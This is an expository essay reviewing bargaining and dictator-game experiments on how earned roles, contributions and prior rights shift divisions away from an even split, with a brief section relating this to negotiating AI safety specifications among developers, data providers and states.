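# Earned entitlements and desert claims in bargaining and dictator experiments, and what they suggest for bargains over AI safety specifications

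## The games, the even split and the kinds of claim

In bargaining and dictator experiments, economists and psychologists have people divide real money under fixed rules in a laboratory to find out how much they share and why. Many participants split the money evenly. Fewer do so when one of them seems to have a claim to more because she won the right to decide, earned the money or produced most of it. An *entitlement* is a person's belief that a role, a sum or a share is rightfully theirs, or a rule under which it is. It is *earned* when it rests on effort, performance or winning a contest rather than on chance. The experiments measure how far such claims move the division from an even split. Their results may bear on a newer kind of negotiation, in which AI developers, the people and firms that supply training data, and states have to agree on what an AI system must not do.

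### Three ways to divide a sum

In the dictator game, the dictator receives a sum of money, say $10, and decides how much to give to a recipient, who must accept it. A dictator who cares only about money keeps the whole $10. Because the recipient cannot retaliate, *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes the game as a pure measure of concern for others.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a division and a responder accepts or rejects it; after a rejection both get nothing. A self-interested responder who must choose between ten cents and nothing takes the ten cents, so a self-interested proposer who foresees this offers the smallest amount possible. But Güth and Kocher (2013) note in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* that any division can be an equilibrium outcome. An equilibrium is a pair of plans from which neither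 player gains by departing alone. If the responder is set on refusing anything under $4, for example, the proposer does best to offer $4. The tiny offer follows only if we rule out threats that a self-interested responder would not carry out once the offer was made.

In free-form bargaining, two people talk without a fixed sequence of offers and may settle on any division they both accept. If they fail to agree, each gets a *disagreement payoff* that both know in advance. Self-interest alone predicts only that neither party will accept less than its disagreement payoff and that together they will leave no money unclaimed. Any division that meets both conditions is consistent with self-interest.

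### The Nash bargaining solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule that picks out one agreement. Write u1 and u2 for what the two parties get from an agreement, and d1 and d2 for their disagreement payoffs. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximises

(u1 − d1)(u2 − d2),

the product of the two gains from agreeing. Nash proved that no other rule meets four conditions at once: the parties waste nothing; parties in identical positions get identical payoffs; the units in which one measures a party's utility make no difference; and removing options that the parties would have passed over anyway leaves the result unchanged.

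With divisible money the answer is simple. Suppose the parties divide a sum M, each values a dollar at a dollar, and M is larger than d1 + d2. If party 1 takes x, party 2 takes M − x, and the product is (x − d1)(M − x − d2). It equals zero at x = d1 and again at x = M − d2, and between those points it traces an arch whose top lies exactly halfway. So

x = (d1 + M − d2)/2 = d1 + (M − d1 − d2)/2,

and party 2 is left with d2 + (M − d1 − d2)/2. Each party gets its disagreement payoff plus half of the gain from agreeing. Hoffman and Spitzer (1985), in *Entitlements, Rights, and Fairness*, apply this to a bargain in which one person can take $12 alone or the pair can share $14: the gain is $2, and the solution is $13 to $1.

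When the disagreement payoffs are equal, the formula gives each party half of M. Bargaining theory then predicts the same even split that most people would call fair, so an experiment that finds an even split cannot show whether strategic bargaining or a concern for fairness produced it. The formula also takes no account of how a party came by its disagreement payoff. Twelve dollars has the same effect on the result whether it was won on a coin toss or earned by an afternoon's work.

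### Why half is the benchmark

Real players do not behave as pure self-interest predicts. Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first ultimatum experiment in 1982, with stakes of 4 or 10 German marks. According to Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, 7 of 21 proposers offered exactly half, and the average offer was 37%. A week later, when the players had experience, the average fell to 32%, only two proposers offered half, and responders rejected 5 of the 21 offers. The general pattern has held in the decades since. Güth and Kocher report that half is the most common offer, average offers are around 40 to 50%, and responders reject nearly all offers well below 20%.

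Dictators give less. Cochard and Flage (2023), in *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, cite an earlier meta-analysis by Christoph Engel in which 64% of dictators gave something and the average gift was 28.3%. Few dictators gave close to that average. *Experiments on norm focusing and losses in dictator games* reports that in Engel's data, which cover 20,813 dictator decisions, the most common choice is to give nothing and the next most common is to give half.

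The gap between the ultimatum and dictator games is informative because a dictator's offer can't be rejected. *Competing fairness ideals underlie wealth inequality across decision contexts* had the same participants divide $1 under both sets of rules, while varying how wealthy each side was. They gave 44 cents on average in the ultimatum game and 28 cents in the dictator game, so some of what looks like generosity in a proposer is an attempt to avoid rejection. Güth and Kocher point out that an even offer can be entirely selfish, because responders reject low offers often enough that offering 40 or 50% earns the proposer the most.

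Economists have two main explanations for why even splits are so common. One assumes that people dislike inequality. Cochard and Flage use the best-known version, by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt (1999), in which a person's utility is her own payoff, minus α times the amount by which she is behind, minus β times the amount by which she is ahead. A dictator who is ahead loses one dollar by passing it on but narrows the gap by two, which is worth 2β to her. If β is below one half she gives nothing, and if it is above one half she gives until the split is even, which matches the two peaks in the data quite well. For a responder offered y out of M, accepting is worth y − α(M − 2y), so she rejects anything below αM/(1 + 2α). With α = 1 and $10 to divide, that threshold is $3.33.

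The other explanation is a social norm. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* reports the theory that a dictator feels discomfort when she departs from an equal split, and that she feels more of it the further she departs and the more she tends to follow rules in general.

These accounts differ once somebody has a claim. The Fehr–Schmidt formula has terms only for final payoffs, not for who earned the $10. A norm, however, can depend on circumstances, and equal division may be the norm only when nobody has a better claim than anybody else. In most of the classic experiments nobody did, because participants divided *windfall money*, which the experimenter gives them without their working for it. Güth and Kocher suggest that participants treated this money as though both had contributed equally. On this reading, the even split results from applying a more general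 rule to equal contributions.

There is some evidence that what people hold at the start can influence a division, even when they haven't earned it. Cochard and Flage pooled 33 studies of games in which two players share a loss. For example, each starts with $10, and together they must give up $10. The possible final payoffs are the same as in sharing a $10 gain, but dictators left their recipients slightly more when sharing the loss. An entitlement experiment therefore has to keep starting holdings constant, as well as the possible final payoffs.

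### What a departure from half can mean

An observer who sees only the final amounts cannot tell why a pair divided $10 into $8 and $2. The person with $8 may be selfish and have had the authority to impose the division. She may instead have had more bargaining power. If her disagreement payoff was $6 and the other person's was nothing, the Nash solution is exactly $8 to $2. Or both may think that she has a right to more, and the person with $2 would have proposed the same division.

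Experimenters can separate these explanations by keeping the rules and payoffs fixed and varying only how people get their roles, by a coin toss in one group and a contest in another. Power is then the same in both groups, so if they divide the money differently, this suggests the claim is the cause. But people who win contests may also be more competitive or tougher bargainers than people who win coin tosses, which could explain the difference instead.

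Results are also harder to interpret when the claim favours the person who decides. A dictator who keeps $8 because she "earned it" might respect earned claims in general, or she might be using the claim as an excuse. Giving the claim to the recipient is a better test, because selfishness cannot explain why dictators would hand over more to someone who earned the money than to someone who did not. Researchers can also remove self-interest by using an *impartial spectator*, a participant who divides money between other people and has no stake in the result. Spectators' choices come closest to revealing a *fairness ideal*, the division a person thinks is right when she sets aside her own interest.

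### Earned, contributed or held beforehand

A claim to a larger share can rest on what a person earned, what she contributed or a right she already held. A quiz winner who gets to divide $10 of the experimenter's money has *earned* her role but contributed nothing to the $10. If two people sell what their machines produce, and one was lucky enough to draw the faster machine, he may have made 15 of the 20 units. He has then *contributed* three quarters of what they divide, but whether he earned three quarters is open to argument. A householder with a legal right to light can object to a tower next door, though he has done no work on it and adds nothing to its rents, because he has a *prior right*, one he held before the talks began. Earning and contributing both support a *desert claim*, a claim to a larger share because of what one did or contributed, while a prior right depends on neither.

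Philosophers draw a related distinction between desert and entitlement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual form of a desert claim as "S deserves M in virtue of B", where S is a subject, M is a treatment, and B is some fact about S that serves as the basis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* contrasts this with entitlement, which depends on a rule that is in force. A customer who buys a faulty product is entitled to a refund if the guarantee promises one. A person can have desert or entitlement without the other. When a grandfather leaves his fortune to a rich and vicious grandchild and nothing to a poor and kind one, the vicious grandchild is entitled to the money but does not deserve it. An athlete who has trained for years may deserve to compete in an event that the organisers cancel, even though no rule entitles her to.

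People who agree that someone deserves more may still disagree about why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an employee who works hard, is productive and loyal, and needs money because of illness in the family. Everyone may support giving the employee a raise, but for different reasons. Some philosophers hold that a person can deserve something only on a basis for which she is responsible, which would rule out a claim based on being lucky enough to draw a fast machine. Others reply that restaurant customers made ill by spoiled food deserve compensation even though they were not responsible for what happened.

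Robert Nozick based his theory of justice in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) on entitlement. He thought a person's holdings are just if they have the right history, meaning that she acquired them justly from an unowned state, received them by voluntary transfer from someone who held them justly, or got them as redress for an earlier injustice. For Nozick, no pattern of shares is just in itself, whether equal or proportional to merit. In his best-known example, a million basketball fans each choose to pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain, who is entitled to the resulting $250,000 whether or not he deserves it. Babcock, writing for Libertarianism.org, calls the distinction between entitlement and desert pivotal to Nozick's dispute with John Rawls, who doubted that anyone deserves the talents from which they profit. Nozick's entitlement is moral, so a bad law could violate it, whereas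 in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's usage any rule in force, good or bad, creates an entitlement.

What the parties believe may predict their behaviour better than either definition. Schlicht (1998), in *Entitlements and Obligations*, defines entitlements as rights that people perceive themselves to have and are disposed to defend, even at a loss to themselves. Obligations are the claims of others that a person accepts and is inclined to honour. A responder who gives up $2 to punish a stingy proposer is defending an entitlement in this sense, and one who lets a quiz winner keep $8 is honouring an obligation. Disputes arise when the two sides' perceptions do not match. In Schlicht's example, a taxi driver takes a detour by mistake and wants the metered fare, while the passenger thinks she owes only the fare for the direct route; in one such quarrel in Munich, the passenger put the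 driver in hospital.

### The safety specification

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of safety-critical AI systems should have to supply a quantitative guarantee of safety, built from three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* states formally which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that outsiders can check. This shows how well the system meets the specification if the world model is right. One of their examples is an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA and has to keep the risk of harmful use below a set limit. The verifier can establish whether the system stays below the limit, but somebody has to choose the limit, and a laboratory that wants its orders filled may prefer a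 looser one than a government that fears an epidemic. Dalrymple and colleagues write that such criteria should ideally be set by collective deliberation. When the affected parties negotiate over the specification's content, the result is a *specification bargain*. Each party may claim more than an equal say: a developer because it built the system, a data provider because it contributed material, a state because it has jurisdiction.

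## Hoffman and Spitzer: winning the right to decide

The first experiments on earned claims in bargaining grew out of a test of the Coase theorem. Suppose smoke from a factory spoils the washing at a laundry next door. According to the theorem, if the two owners can bargain at no cost and enforce their contract, they will choose whatever arrangement is worth most to them together, whether the law lets the factory smoke or gives the laundry a right to clean air. The legal right affects only who pays whom. Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer tested this on students in 1982. The students usually chose the arrangement with the highest joint value, but they divided the money far more evenly than self-interest predicts. Hoffman and Spitzer came to suspect that this was because they had assigned the rights by coin toss.

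### The controller game

Two students, A and B, sat in a room together. A coin toss made one of them the *controller*, who could set both students' payoffs by choosing a number from a payoff table, even if the other objected. The other student could argue for a different number and offer to pay the controller for choosing it. If they agreed on a side payment, they wrote it on a form and the experimenters paid them on those terms. McAdams (1998), in a review of experiments in law and economics, reproduces one of the payoff tables; the last column here adds up the two payoffs.

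| Number | A receives | B receives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $12 | $12 |
| 1 | $4 | $10 | $14 |
| 2 | $6 | $6 | $12 |
| 3 | $8 | $4 | $12 |
| 4 | $9 | $2 | $11 |
| 5 | $10 | $1 | $11 |
| 6 | $11 | $0 | $11 |

Suppose B is the controller. On his own he would choose 0, which pays him $12 and A nothing. Number 1 pays the pair $14, but only $10 of that goes to B, so A has to give him at least $2 of her $4 for him to lose nothing by agreeing. Under the Nash bargaining solution she pays him $3, so he finishes with $13 and she with $1. If A wins the toss instead, her best number is 6, which pays her $11. Agreeing on number 1 now gains the pair $3, and under the Nash solution B pays her $8.50 of his $10, so she finishes with $12.50 and he with $1.50.

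An even split gives each of them $7. If B is the controller, that is $6 less than he would get under the Nash solution and $5 less than the $12 he could have had by ignoring A and choosing 0. Number 1 pays him $10, so he must give A $3 to make the split even. No theory of self-interested bargaining predicts this, because a controller who cares only about money never settles for less than $12. Hard bargaining could explain an even split between people with equal disagreement payoffs, but it cannot explain one in this case.

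Hoffman and Spitzer recorded 114 decisions by pairs and groups of three. In 102 (89%), the participants chose the number with the largest total payoff. Hiding part of the table made little difference to pairs. McAdams reports that 23 of 24 pairs found the best number when both people could see the whole table, and 19 of 20 did when each could see only their own payoffs but could talk about them. The rate dropped markedly only in the most complicated version, where 9 of 15 groups succeeded. In that version, three people had partial information, two of them were joint controllers, and the lower of the two controllers' numbers counted.

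Surprisingly, participants split the money exactly evenly in 47 decisions and within a dollar of evenly in another 15. Together, these 62 decisions made up 54% of the total. Only 36 controllers, or 32%, received at least their *individual maximum*, the most they could have taken alone. Elsewhere in the paper, Hoffman and Spitzer put the number who shared at 67, but the entries in their results table add up to 62.

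Some of this sharing may have been self-interested. Pairs who made decisions in sequence shared in 18 of 20 cases, against 11 of 24 for pairs who met for a single decision. Someone who will face the same partner again has a selfish reason to be generous, since the partner may be able to return the favour or take revenge. The single-decision pairs are therefore a cleaner test of fairness. Even in these pairs, 11 controllers each gave up several dollars to someone who had no further chance to reward them inside the experiment.

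Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, warn against reading too much into the 1982 results because the partners bargained face to face and both had to sign a record of what they agreed. A controller who wanted $13 had to say so to a fellow student who would get $1, and then watch him sign. Embarrassment could lead them to split the money evenly even if both thought the controller's right was worth something.

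### Why side payments matter

The 1982 experiment had no comparison group in which bargaining was impossible, so it could not show that bargaining led people to the best number. Harrison and McKee (1985) added that comparison in *Experimental Evaluation of the Coase Theorem*, using a very similar game. By McAdams's account, none of 12 decisions reached the largest total when participants could not make side payments, while 15 of 17 did when they could and one person had control. In a third version, both people had to agree on a number or risk a poor outcome, and 33 of 34 decisions reached the largest total.

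Without side payments, a selfish B would choose number 0 from the payoff table, and a B who wants equality would choose number 2, where each gets $6. Neither has a reason to choose number 1, although its total is $2 higher than either of the others. If A and B can transfer money afterwards, both kinds of B should choose number 1. The selfish B would then collect a payment from A, and the egalitarian B would pay A. Side payments therefore let people who disagree about how to divide the money agree on the option with the highest total, and they let an observer measure the choice and the division separately. In the 1982 experiment, the choices were almost what the Coase theorem predicts, but the divisions were not.

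The result on totals has held up in other settings. In 1986 Hoffman and Spitzer extended the game to groups of up to twenty, and McAdams reports that 93% of 445 decisions reached the largest total. With Don Coursey they also tested a non-monetary harm. One option gave A $10 and B nothing. The other gave A $10 and B $20, but A had to hold an ounce of a very bitter liquid in her mouth for 20 seconds. In a separate auction, people had valued avoiding the taste at about $4 on average, so the second option was better for the pair. Pairs chose it in all 22 cases in which B had control and in 16 of the 18 in which A had control, even though A would have had no reason to choose it unless B paid her.

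McAdams points out that the experimenters had already brought both people in each pair into one room, invited them to bargain and given them a form for recording payments. Someone who lives beside a noisy dog kennel might never think of offering the owner money or get him to sit down and talk. The experiments show what happens once people have begun to negotiate, but provide little evidence of how often they begin.

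### Telling the winner that she earned it

Perhaps the controllers shared because they didn't think a coin toss entitled them to anything. In an early version of their second paper, presented at a conference in 1983, Hoffman and Spitzer hypothesized that people treat an advantage as a right only if it was allocated in a way they consider fair. If so, a controller who saw her position as mere luck would share, while one who saw it as a right would use it for her own gain.

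To test this, Hoffman and Spitzer varied two things in the 1985 experiment. Some pairs tossed a coin to decide who would be controller, and others played a simple game of skill. Within each group, they told some pairs in the instructions that the winner had "earned" the right to be controller, and told the others only who the controller would be. All four conditions had the same payoffs.

Among the pairs who heard no such statement, 61% of divisions were near-even, whether the pairs tossed a coin or played the game. The figure was 50% for pairs who tossed a coin and heard the statement, and 32% for pairs who played the game and heard it. More than 90% of pairs still chose the number with the largest total. According to McAdams, the statement had a statistically significant effect on the division, while the method of choosing the controller had a weakly significant effect.

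That ranking comes from a statistical comparison across all four conditions. If the two groups who heard the statement were about the same size, their average rate of near-even splits was roughly 41%, or 20 percentage points below the pairs who did not hear it. Switching from the coin to the game lowered near-even splits by 18 points among pairs who heard the statement, but the game's effect has to be averaged over the pairs who did not hear it as well, and Anbarci and Feltovich read the data as showing that winning the game did little by itself. On their reading, controllers used their position only when they had both won it by skill and heard that it was theirs to use, and hearing this mattered more than winning.

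So the instructions may simply have told people how to behave. Students in an experiment look for clues about what the experimenter wants. "You have earned the right to be controller" may persuade them that the controller deserves more, but they could also take it as permission to keep the money, or even as a hint that they ought to. Anbarci and Feltovich say roughly this, that the statement made clear it was acceptable to exploit the position. If so, the experiment measured obedience at least as much as any belief about desert.

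The results offer some evidence that obedience alone doesn't explain how pairs split the money. Pairs who tossed a coin received the same permission as pairs who played the game, so permission alone should have affected both equally. Yet half of the coin-toss pairs still split nearly evenly, compared with a third of the others, so winning by skill seems to have had its own effect. The evidence is not decisive, because "earned" is a strange word for the result of a coin toss, and students who found it silly may also have ignored the hint that they could keep the money. A cleaner test would tell controllers that they are free to keep the money without saying that they have earned it. If those controllers shared just as little, desert would not be needed to explain the result.

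Both members of the pair also heard the statement. It may lead the controller to ask for more, her partner to resist less, or both, and the final division does not show which happened. In Schlicht's terms, the same words can create an entitlement in one person and an obligation in the other.

Even when controllers had won a contest of skill and been told the position was rightfully theirs, people did not behave as the Nash solution predicts. Anbarci and Feltovich note that these controllers still received less on average than their disagreement payoffs, so on average they would have earned more by refusing to deal. An earned right made many people less willing to split evenly, but some attachment to sharing, or some discomfort at refusing a person face to face, remained.

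### Harrison and McKee's rival explanation

Harrison and McKee doubted that fairness was the right explanation. They chose their controllers by coin toss, as in 1982, but found two ways to get most of them to stop sharing.

One was to raise the surplus, the amount the pair could gain by agreeing. McAdams reports that when it was $1, participants divided the money altruistically in 9 of 15 decisions, and when it was $2 they did so in only 1 of 9. With so few decisions the size of the effect is very uncertain, although a difference this large would arise by chance only about three times in a hundred. It is also not obvious why a larger surplus should have this effect. If a controller can take d alone and the pair can gain a further s by agreeing, an even split gives her (d + s)/2 and so costs her

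d − (d + s)/2 = (d − s)/2.

With d = $12 and s = $2, the cost is the $5 from the example above. A larger surplus lowers this cost unless d rises too, so the controllers who shared less were not necessarily reacting to a higher cost of sharing. A more natural reading is that students took the bargaining more seriously when they had more to gain.

The other way was to give participants experience of bargaining without sole control. Some first played under joint control, where both had to agree on a number, and if they failed to agree, they got a random payoff or nothing. Harrison and McKee then gave one of them sole control. Of these trained controllers, 13 of 17 (76%) took at least their individual maximum, compared with 32% of the controllers in 1982. On this account, many of the original controllers shared because they did not grasp what sole control was worth, whereas the trained controllers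 had learned this by negotiating without it.

This seriously challenges the idea that people will use a bargaining position only if they have earned it, because these controllers had earned nothing. But the training may have changed more than their understanding. Someone who moves from joint to sole control can infer that the experimenter meant the change to matter, which is much the same message as the word "earned". The training may also have affected the partner, who had recently had a veto and now plainly did not. And experience alone can't explain the result, since the pairs in 1982 who made decisions in sequence also gained experience but shared more than the others. Both the kind of experience and whether the pairs expected to deal with each other again seem to have mattered.

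In a 1988 study by Schwab that McAdams reviews, a right that nobody had earned also affected the outcome, even though it gave its holder no power to decide alone. Students of labour law and industrial relations negotiated a contract between a company and a union, covering wages, holidays, noise and whether the company could move work to a non-union plant. Some pairs started from a rule that the company could move the work unless they agreed otherwise, and others from the opposite rule. Under bargaining theory, the rule should not affect how much each side gains, because the pairs were free to drop it. Union negotiators nevertheless did significantly better when the rule favoured them. Schwab concluded that people acted as though they had to buy the right from whichever side started with it.

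The prior right here was only a default, but it still shifted the division. Schwab's students were less successful at finding all the possible gains. All 108 contracts dealt with noise efficiently, but only 33 included enough days of holiday to use up the gains available on that issue, and one contract in five was efficient on every issue. The students were negotiating four issues at once, without seeing each other's preferences, and for a grade instead of cash. McAdams lists several of these differences as possible reasons and notes that it is impossible to tell from the experiment which one was responsible.

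### Earned disagreement payoffs

Later experimenters removed two of the features that make the early results hard to interpret. They had participants bargain anonymously over computers, and they varied the disagreement payoffs step by step instead of giving one person complete control, which let them measure how strongly people respond to a better or worse position. Under the Nash solution, an extra pound on a person's own disagreement payoff should raise her share by 50 pence, and an extra pound on her opponent's should lower it by 50 pence. The sizes of the two effects add up to one, compared with zero among people who always split evenly whatever their disagreement payoffs.

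In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) had a computer draw the disagreement payoffs at random and found that participants responded to them only about half as much as theory predicts. In the *Nash demand game*, each person names one demand without knowing the other's, and both get their disagreement payoffs if the demands add up to more than the amount available. The response in this game was about 40% of what theory predicts. It rose to about 60% when participants could send proposals back and forth until one accepted. Demanding half is a safe guess for someone who cannot see the other person's demand, so part of the pull towards an even split in the demand game may have more to do with coordination than with fairness.

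In their 2017 experiment, Anbarci and Feltovich had participants earn their disagreement payoffs. Students at the University of Aberdeen spent five minutes using a code to turn strings of letters into numbers, at 15 pence for each correct string, and then bargained over £10. In about a quarter of the pairs, one person had earned more than £5 and so would have done better with no agreement than with an even split. When these pairs could exchange proposals, they came close to the theoretical prediction. In all other cases, pairs still responded too little to their disagreement payoffs, and severely so in the demand game when neither person had earned more than £5.

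The 1982 controllers, by contrast, could have taken roughly 80% of the money alone and still gave half of it away. Earned payoffs may partly explain the difference, but so may the anonymity of a computer screen. We cannot tell from the 2017 experiment how much earning contributed, because every participant earned their payoff and there was no comparison group.

Feltovich (2019), in *Is earned bargaining power more fully exploited?*, made the comparison using three groups. In the first, performance on a task determined each person's disagreement payoff. The second did the same task but received disagreement payoffs at random, and the third received them at random and did no task. The second group matters because people who have just worked for several minutes may be more tired or take the session more seriously, and either could change how they bargain even if the work gave them no claim to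 anything. Comparing the first two groups let Feltovich hold the work constant and vary only whether it determined the disagreement payoffs.

People responded more to their bargaining position when they had earned it. Doing the task without earning the position often made some difference, but usually not a statistically significant one. This is better evidence that earning matters than the 1985 experiment provides, because the groups differ in the source of the payoffs and the result doesn't depend on whether people were told they had "earned" something. Some of the difference could still arise because people who are good at the task bargain harder, since earning puts them in the strong positions and random assignment does not.

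### Paying someone not to take what you have earned

So far the person with the better claim has also had the power to insist on it. But the person under threat can also have the better claim, and McAdams suspected that concerns about fairness might then prevent a deal. People may refuse to pay a polluter to stop, even when the payment would leave them better off, because they think he should not profit from polluting. The early controller games were too abstract to provoke this reaction because no player harmed another.

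Bar-Gill and Engel (2016), in *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights*, came closer to McAdams's case. They gave two anonymous participants 40 units of experimental money each. A token was worth 30 units to one of them, H, and nothing to the other, L. L could make a single offer, which H had to accept or reject. In the baseline condition, L owned the token and named a price for selling it. In the "take" condition, H held the token from the start, but L could take it away and named a price for leaving it alone. In a third condition, the token was destroyed unless they agreed. A selfish L should ask for almost 30 units in all three conditions, and a selfish H should pay.

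H rejected 8 of 36 offers in each condition, although a person who objects to paying for what she already has should reject more in the second than in the first. The average price was also similar, at about 21 units when L owned the token and 20 when L could take it. The threat of destruction changed neither measure significantly. The threat to take was credible, since L took the token after 27 of the 39 failed negotiations across all the versions with taking, despite gaining nothing by it. With 36 pairs in each condition, Bar-Gill and Engel could reliably have detected only a fairly large difference, of around 0.6 standard deviations or more, so they could have missed a modest reluctance to pay.

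Perhaps H had no strong feelings about a token that the experimenter had handed over. Bar-Gill and Engel therefore ran another version of the "take" condition in which the instructions called taking "stealing". The average price stayed at 20 units. The share of pairs who reached a deal fell from 78% to 64%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

They then had whoever started with the token earn it by counting the ones in ten tables of ones and zeros. When L had earned the token and could sell it, 83% of pairs reached a deal. When H had earned it and L threatened to take it, 64% did. McAdams feared this pattern, but the evidence for it is weak (p = 0.06), and Bar-Gill and Engel are reluctant to read much into it, partly because prices did not differ significantly between the two groups.

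The price changed clearly only when H had earned the token and the instructions also described taking it as stealing. L then asked for 17.9 units on average, compared with 20.8 when L had earned the token and sold it (p = 0.003). The two groups differed in who did the work, whether L owned the token, and what the instructions said, so the lower price can't be attributed to any one of these. Still, as in the 1985 result, earning had its clearest effect when the experimenter also stated the claim explicitly.

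L may have shown restraint for reasons other than respect for H's work. Bar-Gill and Engel think L correctly anticipated that H would hold out for better terms. Deals were no less common as a result, and 79% of pairs reached one. If Bar-Gill and Engel are right, an earned claim can improve its holder's terms even against an opponent who doesn't accept it, provided the opponent expects her to defend it. But the improvement was limited. H had done the counting and held the token, and she still paid L well over half its value to be left alone.

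## Winning the role of proposer or dictator

Elizabeth Hoffman next moved the contest from the face-to-face bargaining of 1985 to the ultimatum and dictator games, where the winner proposes or dictates the division. In *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (1991), Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues had strangers play once, without talking or learning whom they had played. A journal published the study in 1994, and economists have since cited it for the claim that people who earn a role use it more selfishly.

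### The quiz and the sale

Twelve students took part in each session. In the contest version, they all answered the same ten general-knowledge questions, and the experimenters ranked them by the number of correct answers, breaking ties by speed. The top six became proposers or dictators. The experimenters paired the first student with the seventh, the second with the eighth, and so on through the sixth with the twelfth. They told everyone that the top six would "have earned the right" to the role and that it was a definite advantage. In the comparison version there was no quiz, and the experimenters assigned the roles at random without saying so.

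Hoffman and colleagues also varied how they described the task. Some students read that $10 had been "provisionally allocated to each pair", a phrase that comes from earlier experiments by Robert Forsythe and others and suggests that the money belongs to both people. Other students played a seller, who named a price, or a buyer, who decided whether to pay it. At a price of $8, the seller received $8 and the buyer $2, and if the buyer refused, both got nothing, so the sale was an ultimatum game over $10. In the dictator version, the buyer had to accept the seller's price. The researchers thought a sale might make a lopsided division seem legitimate.

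When pairs divided $10 and nobody had earned a role, more than 85% of proposers offered $4 or more. Fewer than 45% did when the experimenters combined the quiz with the sale. We have to look at each comparison separately to see how much of this drop came from the quiz.

| Game | Comparison | p-value for lower offers |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | Quiz against no quiz, dividing $10 | 0.04 |
| Ultimatum | Quiz against no quiz, sale | 0.21 |
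| Ultimatum | Sale against dividing $10, no quiz | 0.03 |
| Ultimatum | Sale against dividing $10, quiz | 0.22 |
| Ultimatum | Quiz and sale against neither | below 0.005 |
| Dictator | Quiz against no quiz, sale | 0.01 |

In the ultimatum game, the evidence that winning a contest makes proposers tougher consisted of two comparisons. The quiz lowered offers when students divided $10, a result just inside the usual 5% significance threshold, but its effect was well outside that threshold when they bought and sold. A modest effect in both settings could easily produce these two results in such small samples. Framing the game as a sale had about as much influence as the quiz, and Hoffman and colleagues attribute much of the combined drop in offers to the sale alone.

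The study also can't separate the effect of the contest from that of the experimenters' statement about it, because every student who took the quiz also read that the winners had earned their role. In the 1985 experiment, that statement seemed to matter more than the contest itself. The quiz also paid 25 cents for each correct answer, so winners had already worked and made a little money before they bargained, unlike students in the comparison group.

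The quiz had a clearer effect on dictators. In the sale version, 4% of quiz winners gave $4 and none gave $5. By comparison, about 20% of Forsythe's dictators, who had earned nothing and were simply dividing $10, gave $4 or more. Still, more than 20% of the quiz winners gave $3 or $4.

### Dictators whom nobody could identify

Hoffman and colleagues knew that students might take "earned the right" as a hint about what to do, so they ran a dictator experiment in which not even the experimenters could find out what any one person had given.

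Fourteen students in one room each collected an unmarked envelope and opened it inside a large cardboard box. Twelve of the envelopes contained ten $1 bills and ten blank slips of paper, and the other two contained twenty blank slips. Each student pocketed any ten of the bills and slips and sealed the other ten in the envelope, so all the envelopes felt equally thick. A fellow student then took the envelopes to a second room and handed them out. Someone who received only blank slips couldn't tell whether her dictator had kept all the money or had never had any.

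Of the 36 dictators who had money to give, two thirds gave nothing and 84% gave a dollar or less. Two split the money evenly, and one gave away $9. These dictators gave significantly less than every other group in the study except the quiz winners in the sale version, where the difference was close to significant (p = 0.09).

Hoffman and colleagues conclude that most of what looks like generosity in these games is players' concern about what others will think of them. Students may not want to look greedy, or may worry that the experimenters won't invite them back. If so, a quiz winner may keep more because she thinks anyone watching would excuse it, not because she believes she deserves it.

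These explanations predict different behavior when nobody can see the dictators' choices. Quiz winners who sincerely believe they deserve more should still keep more than other dictators, while those using the win as an excuse would no longer need one. Hoffman and colleagues did not run the quiz under full anonymity, so they could not make this comparison. A difference would have been hard to detect anyway, because gifts could not fall much further when two thirds of dictators in the anonymous sessions already gave nothing. Those sessions also differed from the others in several ways, including separate rooms, a higher attendance fee and cash in envelopes. The elaborate precautions to hide choices may also have led participants to think that the experimenters expected selfish ones.

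### A fair procedure or a deserved reward

A quiz gives everyone an equal chance at the better role, and it also ranks people by merit. Either could explain why winners feel entitled to keep more. Schurter and Wilson (2009), in *Justice and Fairness in the Dictator Game*, compare such a quiz to qualifying laps in motor racing, where the fastest driver starts in front. The other drivers may accept her position because they all had the same two laps to beat her, or because she was faster.

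To separate the two, Schurter and Wilson had 86 dictators at George Mason University divide $16 after getting their role in one of four ways. One group took a quiz about the university, and the higher-scoring half became dictators. In the die-roll group, one person in each pair picked odd or even, an experimenter rolled a die in front of a participant, and whoever won the roll became the dictator. This gave both people an equal chance but did not make either more deserving. In the seniority group, the students who had completed or were taking the most course credits became dictators. They had reported their credits before knowing why, and a first-year student had no chance of winning, so the ranking did not come from a fair contest. In the last group, a computer chose the dictators, and participants were not told how.

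| Basis for the role | Explicit equal chance | Ranking by merit | Average gift | Median gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced | No | No | $5.70 (35%) | $6.00 |
| Die roll | Yes | No | $5.45 (34%) | $6.50 |
| Quiz | Yes | Yes | $3.77 (24%) | $3.50 |
| Seniority | No | Yes | $2.95 (18%) | $2.00 |

Dictators gave less when the role went to the person with more merit, but giving people an explicit equal chance at the role made no detectable difference. Schurter and Wilson conclude that rewarding merit ("justice") makes dictators feel entitled to the money and that equal opportunity ("fairness") does not.

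The evidence is stronger for seniority than for the quiz. Senior students gave significantly less than the die-roll winners (p = 0.008) and the unannounced dictators (p = 0.005). For the quiz, the corresponding values are 0.047 and 0.037, but these come from one-tailed tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would roughly double them, to above 0.05. In a second test, which compares whole distributions of gifts, the seniority group again differed significantly from the two groups without a merit ranking, but the quiz group did not. With about 20 dictators in each group, the quiz may still have had an effect, but its size is very uncertain.

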